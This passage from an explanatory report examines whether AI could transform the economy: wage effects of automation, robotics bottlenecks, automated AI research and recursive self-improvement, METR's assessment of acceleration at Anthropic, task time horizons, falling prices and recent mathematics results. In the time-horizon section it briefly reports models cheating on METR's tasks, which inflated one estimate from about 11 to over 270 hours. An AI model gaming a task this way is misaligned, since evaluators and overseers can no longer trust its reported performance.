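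These results depend on how quickly firms can build data centres and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 10% higher than without AI, but it would be 9% lower if capital responded very slowly and 30% higher if firms could get as much capital as they wanted at the usual return. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) similarly argues that price changes and bottlenecks could make automation benefit workers, though only under certain conditions.

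Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI. Korinek and colleagues give an example with the same gains as the substantial scenario, except that AI nearly always replaces the worker, no new tasks are created and capital is in short supply. GDP rises by 7.2%, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

### A difference of kind or of degree

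Narrower automation and transformative AI differ in degree when judged by the size of the change they cause. With *s* at 0.5, making 68% of tasks free would raise the ceiling on output about tenfold. With *s* at 0.3, the same increase would require making 80% of tasks free. People would still be necessary either way, but few would hesitate to call the result transformative.

Past growth also came largely from partial automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as much. That estimate is uncertain because a language model judged which tasks machines had taken over and when. If tasks were really automated half as fast, the estimated gap between how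 much machines and people improved each year almost disappears.

Automation becomes different in kind once machines can do every task that production depends on. Until then, a shortage of people eventually limits the gains from adding machines. Afterwards, machines can make more machines, and the economy can grow as fast as it accumulates them. Growiec and colleagues model this as a change in the elasticity of substitution between human thinking and AI. While AI is a tool, the elasticity is below 1 and production requires both. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, the elasticity is above 1 and human input becomes optional. Computing hardware and robots, rather than labour, then limit output.

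Removing the labour bottleneck doesn't guarantee fast growth, however. Jones and Tonetti's simulations start with an economy that has capital worth 2.5 times its yearly output, invests a fifth of that output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If machines did everything, capital and output would each grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If the same capital produced twice as much, growth would be 11%, and if it produced four times as much, 27%. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that keep getting more productive, or people who invest much more.

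People might also be unable to tell for decades which kind of automation they are living through. Jones and Tonetti simulated one economy in which 3% of tasks always need people and another in which machines eventually do everything. When they assumed that automation continues at its historical pace, the two economies grew at almost the same rate for about 75 years. After that, growth in the economy that still needed people fell towards the slow rate at which people improve, while growth in the other exploded. When they assumed instead that all machines improve as fast as computers have, the explosion came before 2060.

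Transformative AI would affect wages differently from narrower automation. With partial automation, wages for a scarce human skill can keep rising. Once AI can replicate the skill, employers have no reason to pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to replace it. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $3 of computing, the accountant can't expect to earn much more than $3 an hour. In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the economist Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may converge to this cost and that labour's share of income approaches zero.

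Restrepo's result holds even if people keep some jobs, because he separates essential work from accessory work, which the economy can grow without. This distinction matters for claims that some jobs will always be safe from automation. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport and teaching kindergarten among the tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, and in their model any such task holds back the whole economy. But a shortage of human footballers seems unlikely to limit the output of medicine or steel. If people are left with only tasks like that, the economy could behave as though automation were complete.

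### Physical work and robots

AI that can do only cognitive work would leave a large bottleneck in place. About 62% of US workers are in occupations that Korinek and colleagues classify as cognitive. If AI did all their work at no cost and they moved into other jobs, the ceiling formula gives output about seven times as large with *s* at 0.5, or four times with *s* at 0.3. Growth would then slow, because people would still have to do physical work such as laying cables and cooking meals.

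Even these figures overstate how much work software could do, because the cognitive group includes nurses, surgeons and schoolteachers, who do much of their work with their hands or in person. Many displaced workers would also struggle to retrain. In recent years, only about one in ten unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside the cognitive occupations.

Robots that could do physical work would remove this limit, which is why Jones pairs AI for cognitive tasks with "A.I. plus advanced robots for physical tasks" when asking what happens if machines can do everything more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, and end their scenarios at 2030 largely for that reason. Their extreme scenario is therefore a very fast version of narrower automation, in which people still do about 70% of the work.

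Robots would also spread differently from software. A company can copy a program almost instantly onto any computer it has, but somebody must manufacture each robot, supply its materials and maintain it. Growiec and colleagues think manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, and that a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers at the expense of cognitive workers. If electricians' wages rose because of the shortage, for example, they would stay high only until robots could do the same work for less.

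## Automated research as a route to transformation

A shortage of robots might not last long if AI also did the research needed to design and mass-produce them. Many safety researchers broadly expect AI to take over research, especially research on AI itself, while most people still have jobs. They think its discoveries will then make it possible to automate most other jobs.

### Why research might come first

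AI research is unusually easy to automate. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots. Researchers can often score the results automatically, for example by checking whether a change to the training method lets a model predict text better with the same amount of computing. Developers also face few barriers to adoption. A hospital that wants to replace a nurse has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients, but an AI company can put a new model to work on its own code as soon as it finishes training.

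AI companies also have internal models stronger than the public ones and run them with far more computing than outside users can, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

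Safety researchers care about the order in which work is automated because automating AI research might lead to automating the rest. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner granted that robotics might take longer, and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. But "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough", he wrote, because automated AI engineers would solve the remaining problems. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) takes this passage as the starting point for its economic model.

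### Karnofsky's PASTA

In August 2021 Karnofsky broadened the idea and named it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It means AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems, so a sufficiently complete set of Drexler's bounded services would qualify.

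PASTA is narrower than the condition about scientists in Karnofsky's 2016 definition. Nobody could apply that condition with confidence until a transition had happened, whereas PASTA refers only to an ability, which researchers could in principle test at the time. The ability also has to cover science and technology in general. An AI system that did all the work of inventing cheap fusion power but was useless in every other field might meet the 2016 condition but would not be PASTA.

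The definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. Software that could do everything a scientist does, at the same speed and cost, would add no more than hiring another scientist. Karnofsky expected much more because the supply of new ideas depends on how many minds are working, and a developer can copy software far faster than a society can raise and train people.

### The feedback loop

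The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in the mid-1960s, when he wrote that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design even better machines. In current AI companies it would work roughly as follows:

1. AI systems do some of the work of AI researchers, such as proposing changes to a training method, writing the code and running the experiments.
2. The research produces better methods, which let a developer get more ability from the same chips.
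3. The developer uses these methods to train a better model, or to run more copies of a model on the same chips.
4. The new model, or the larger number of copies, does more research than before.

Each round of research also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so progress accelerates only if the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation like this:

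growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, in this case how much useful work AI software gets out of a given set of chips. *R* is the amount of research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

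If *R* stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises, so steady progress with human researchers requires more and more of them. For example, if *λ* is 1, *β* is 2 and research effort grows by 10% a year, technology can keep improving by about 5% a year.

Once AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if it is smaller. The table gives an example of each case, assuming a fixed set of chips and a first doubling of *A* that takes a year.

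| Doubling of software efficiency | Months, if *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 | Months, if *λ* = 1 and *β* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 135 |

In the accelerating case, the equation implies an infinite number of doublings within about 41 months, which economists call a singularity. This can't happen, because software efficiency has some limit, and the equation stops being useful well before that point.

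A fading loop could still be enough to transform the economy, even without any lasting acceleration. Suppose the switch to AI researchers makes total research effort ten times as large overnight. The first doubling of software efficiency would then take 1.2 months instead of 12. Progress would slow from there, but by the time the pace fell back to one doubling a year, just over two years later, software would be about a hundred times more efficient.

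Acceleration is harder to achieve because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that *R* is the square root of their product, and the supply of computing for experiments is fixed. Doubling the amount of thinking then raises *R* by only about 41%. With the values in the accelerating column, every doubling would take 12 months, so progress would neither accelerate nor slow down. But better software may also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would restore some of the acceleration.

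### Davidson's models from 2023 to 2026

Tom Davidson, whose 2021 survey of growth models was discussed earlier, built a detailed model of the loop for Open Philanthropy in 2023. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in both research and the wider economy, while companies spend more on chips as AI becomes more valuable. Davidson's median estimate from the model was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

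Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered software progress alone. They asked what would happen if AI fully automated AI research but the supply of chips did not grow any faster. The answer depended on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and how far software was from its efficiency limits. They gave a 60% chance that the resulting explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current rate into one year.

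*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theory. It extends the equation to several kinds of research, where progress in one aids the others. Better software might help engineers design better chips, for instance, and better chips would allow more software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

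This condition is easier to meet than the one for software alone. Even if gains from software research alone would fade, their effects on chips and research funding could keep progress accelerating. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this result as long as tasks were automated quickly enough.

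The theory is much better developed than the measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves several important quantities to future work, including an empirical estimate of whether the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds once money can feed back into research, and the returns to research when progress is not following its usual steady path. The paper proposes surveys and field experiments inside AI companies to improve the estimates. Until better estimates exist, plausible values can support forecasts of either explosive growth or fading progress.

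### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct public evidence that the loop has begun concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

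The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

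METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less secure than the doubled pace, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI and outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

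Readers can't check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, and it acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, since the published benchmark data alone are compatible with a much smaller acceleration.

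Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that there was a single jump in ability and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's public models alone, he notes, could still support that view. He adds that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

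Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to make human researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), a post on her blog. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve as developers use more training compute and researchers find better methods. If better methods accounted for 60% of the earlier pace of improvement and compute continues to grow as before, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

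Research depends on experiments as well as labour. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, then for methods to improve two to three times faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the current speed-up to around ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

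This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are not very good at judging how much slower they would be without a tool, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experimental computing, a 2.7-fold acceleration in methods would require only a roughly 4.4-fold acceleration in labour. But the direction of the argument seems right. Unless labour was the only input to progress, AI must have sped up labour more than it sped up progress overall.

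Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Six months of the models' own ratings can't support much confidence in that date, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over.

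Anthropic had also reported that, in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve, though some of his colleagues disagreed. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that the other work was not a strict bottleneck, or that much of the extra code had little value. One reader of Kwa's post favoured something like the second explanation, arguing that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without making good ideas more common.

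### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. He argued that most methods for making AI useful only use intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so developers should track this measure and include it in shared safety standards.

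The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value is better. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

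AI-assisted research might have caused this, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The change in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human discoveries together and then used the chips it had accumulated, loss could have fallen suddenly with little help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but it explains the timing well. A few months of later models aren't enough to show whether the faster rate will last.

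Loss also leaves out a large part of recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

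Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. OpenAI's record is therefore weaker evidence for the feedback loop than METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR measured what models could do and investigated why they were improving.

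### Experiments, approvals and research judgement

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, other sciences may not speed up as much, because they depend on physical experiments and regulatory approvals, which Benjamin Jones counts as bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test and approve. An AI system that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven, making the process only about 1.4 times as fast.

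AI could still increase the number of drugs in development. If it produced ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough laboratories and volunteers to test them, ten times as many drugs could reach patients each year. But the first would still take seven years to arrive. Better simulations might also replace some experiments, although researchers would need experimental data to know which simulations to trust.

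AI research also has waiting times, but they are much shorter. gw cites outside estimates that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding is consistent with Jones because it concerns software research at one company, not the time it takes to test a drug or build a power station.

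The figures from Anthropic are also compatible with Jones's fourfold limit for AI that does a quarter of human research tasks. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's work when METR estimated that progress had doubled. The comparison is rough, because leading a project isn't the same as doing all its tasks and Claude also helps with work that people lead, but it suggests that bottlenecks and substantial acceleration can coexist.

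Judgement about which research is worth doing may be a more lasting bottleneck within AI companies. In November 2026, METR published tests relevant to this question in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was for models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

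Reinforcement learning needs a clear measure of success, which a new research direction may not provide for months or years. If people still have to choose the directions, faster experiments will eventually give them more results than they can assess. But cheap experiments can partly replace good judgement, because a company that can test a hundred ideas has less need to know in advance which ten are best.

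### Why the models give opposite results

In Davidson and colleagues' model, a singularity can occur within six years, but in Korinek and colleagues' September 2026 scenarios, faster research adds little to US growth by 2030. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the contrast comes largely from differences in the models' assumptions and the outcomes measured.

Timing explains much of this, because the scenarios end at the start of 2030 and better research raises the growth rate of productivity, which takes time to affect its level. If AI-assisted research doubled productivity growth from 1% to 2% a year at the beginning of 2028, productivity would be only about 2% higher than otherwise by 2030 and about 13% higher by 2040. Automating existing tasks works faster, since a firm benefits as soon as a machine starts doing the work.

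The two models also assume different amounts of automation. Davidson and colleagues' simulation fully automates software research, so human judgement no longer limits it. The scenarios leave most work to people and omit part of the feedback loop. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research stopped at around 60%, the scenarios would probably be the better guide, at least for a while. If that share reached 100%, the scenarios would omit the most important effect.

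Another difference is how far progress in software carries over to the rest of the economy. An AI company can double the efficiency of its models without making houses cheaper to build. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automation outside software turns better AI into better chips and higher output, which funds more research. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

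The doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't yet show which assumptions are right. In the fading example, a large jump in research effort also brought a burst of rapid progress, and for the first year or so an outside observer might not have been able to tell it from the start of an explosion. A better test would be whether progress keeps speeding up after the initial jump, without a matching increase in chips or staff. For the wider economy, researchers would also need to see automated research shortening development times for things other than software, such as robots and medicines.

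## Which present trends are precursors

The faster progress at Anthropic is one of many trends that people cite as early signs of transformative AI. Others include the growing length of the tasks that agents can finish, the falling price of AI and a run of solved mathematics problems. Someone who calls such a trend a precursor may be making any of three claims:

- The present method is enough. Developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up what they already do, with more data, more computing power and routine improvements.
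- A present system has a necessary capacity in weaker form. For example, an agent that can plan a day's programming may have a weaker version of the ability to plan a year's research.
- The trend is a causal step. It helps to bring transformative AI about, whether or not it looks anything like it.

One of these claims can be true without the other. The balloons of 1783 had an airliner's central capacity in weaker form, since they could carry people through the air, but building larger balloons could not have led to an airliner. Graphics chips were developed for video games and later made it cheap to train large neural networks. They were a causal step towards today's AI, even though video games were not an early form of language model.

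The claim about the method needs evidence that performance keeps improving with scale on every kind of work that matters, and one necessary ability that doesn't improve would refute it. To show that a system has a weaker form of a capacity, researchers have to test that capacity under realistic conditions, because a model can do well on a test for reasons that don't apply to real work. A claim that a trend helps cause transformative AI needs a mechanism, and some reason to think that such AI would come later, or not at all, without the trend.

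### The argument for a few general methods

In 2016 Karnofsky gave an early argument that existing methods might be nearly enough. He distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. Many people he spoke to assumed that each function needs its own algorithm. In their view, reading scientific papers might require one method and choosing good research questions another, so progress would come from a great many specialised insights. Others suspected that the brain uses a small set of algorithms repeatedly. If so, a few general methods could bring rapid progress on almost everything.

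Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and the history of AI were compatible with both views. Most earlier progress had come from specialised approaches, but deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had begun to work on very different problems. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, lower than a trained human's 5.1%. Deep learning also improved speech recognition, and one system learned many Atari games without separate tuning for each. He thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

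Karnofsky also relied on a list of "core open problems" that six researchers were compiling, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. It was not clear that the list was very long or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error, and many seemed to overlap. This was fairly weak evidence because, as Karnofsky acknowledged, his three main advisers were close friends early in their careers, and the group could have missed many problems.

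Ten years later, the general view looks much better than its rival. Models of the same basic kind now translate, write software and prove theorems, without a separate algorithm for each. It is less clear whether the one to three breakthroughs have already happened. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, probably counts as one, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be another.

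Karnofsky also said that creativity stops being a major challenge once an AI system has a strong model of its problem and of how to evaluate solutions. This has held up well in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. It gives less reason to expect progress on work whose quality nobody can easily evaluate, where models are still weakest.

### Two candidates from 2021

In a version of their paper that cites research up to 2021, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named offline reinforcement learning and scaled-up language models as technologies that might have effects as large as electricity's. They meant these as examples, not predictions, but they were specific enough to judge now.

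In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions from a fixed record of past ones, without trying anything itself. A hospital could, in principle, train such a system on old patient files. The main difficulty is that the system may prefer actions the records barely cover. Suppose it compares 100 rarely used treatments, each actually worth 5 points, and its estimates are typically off by about 3. The treatment with the highest estimate will seem to be worth 12 or 13 points, and the system will recommend it because of the error. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hoped that work of this kind would let businesses and hospitals automate decisions from start to finish.

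That has not happened on anything like the scale they imagined. Reinforcement learning became very important, but mostly in a different form, in which language models make many fresh attempts at problems and a program checks the answers.

Language models have proved a far better candidate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cited evidence that they would keep improving with more size and data, with no plateau in sight, and expected them to make it practical to operate machines in ordinary language. They thought it plausible that systems combining language interfaces with powerful decision-making engines could lead to the replacement of most current jobs, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They also thought that reinforcement learning, together with models that handle images as well as text, might automate substantial parts of science. Today's agents roughly combine a language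 interface with a decision-making engine, but developers needed reinforcement learning and tools to build them, which counts against the claim that scaling up text prediction alone would be enough for transformative AI. Whether some mixture of existing methods will be enough remains open.

### Asking experts for warning signs

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to identify precursors in advance so that they can serve as warning signs. It calls these warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Organisers choose an outcome, such as AI that can do most human work, and ask experts which milestones would have to come before it. The experts then draw a diagram together, with an arrow from each milestone to the others it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching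 it could lead to progress in many directions.

With this method, experts look for causal steps and commit themselves before they know what will happen. One canary from a trial of the method was flexible memory, the ability to store reusable information and update it as new knowledge arrives. It can be hard to tell whether such a milestone has been reached. Agents can keep notes and revise them, as they did in the Bun port, but Dupoux and colleagues would say that the underlying model had learned nothing. Experts could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on a test along with the milestone. Even then, AI might reach the outcome through steps the experts hadn't identified.

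### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, is the best-known evidence that current systems have a weaker form of a capacity transformative AI would need. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart of this measure on social media often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

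METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that an agent succeeds, *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

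| When METR reported it | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | About a work week |

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached only about six hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. Experienced forecasters were too cautious. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast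 much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

A horizon of a week refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so a week means a week for a freelancer, not for an employee who knows the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. Near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third.

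Long horizons are also hard to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set that METR used until this autumn took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. The November update added much longer tasks, which should make long horizons easier to measure.

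A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it doesn't affect the rise since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

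### Paid projects and everyday work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to paid work. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers and include architectural drawings, animated videos and games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's finished work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

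The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. This is strong evidence that AI is very quickly getting better at whole projects, not just pieces of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%, so much of the rise depends on one model. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many jobs.

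Results from inside companies are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's data showed agents completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for running models.

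In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data like these to argue that the usual charts mislead people. He estimated from benchmark scores how long a task various models should be able to finish with 80% reliability. These estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models could finish in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. For OpenAI, his figures imply a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes. He also found that the gap between benchmark estimates and internal work had grown between June and October.

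Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With *b* at 1, that alone would reduce the measured horizon to a quarter of its length. It wouldn't explain a factor of 33, and much of the rest probably comes from the messiness of real work.

AI models are improving even at judgement, although METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. According to Newsroom America, the models' designs were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Agents therefore seem to have a weaker form of the judgement that research requires, but nobody has a good measure of how quickly it is improving. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

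### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, so prices for some abilities drop much faster than for others.

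Cheaper AI is a plausible causal step toward transformative AI, though it isn't a weaker form of any capacity such systems would need. Consider a task that AI can do well for $500 and a person for $50. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, AI becomes cheaper than the person in about 11 months. So once AI can do a job well, it will probably soon cost less than the worker. The trend is much weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do the job, and companies may spend more as prices fall. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

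### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI doing work that only exceptional people could do before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. In November 2026 AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which had been a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

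This makes it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. djbinder also checked whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which might be easier than building a theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

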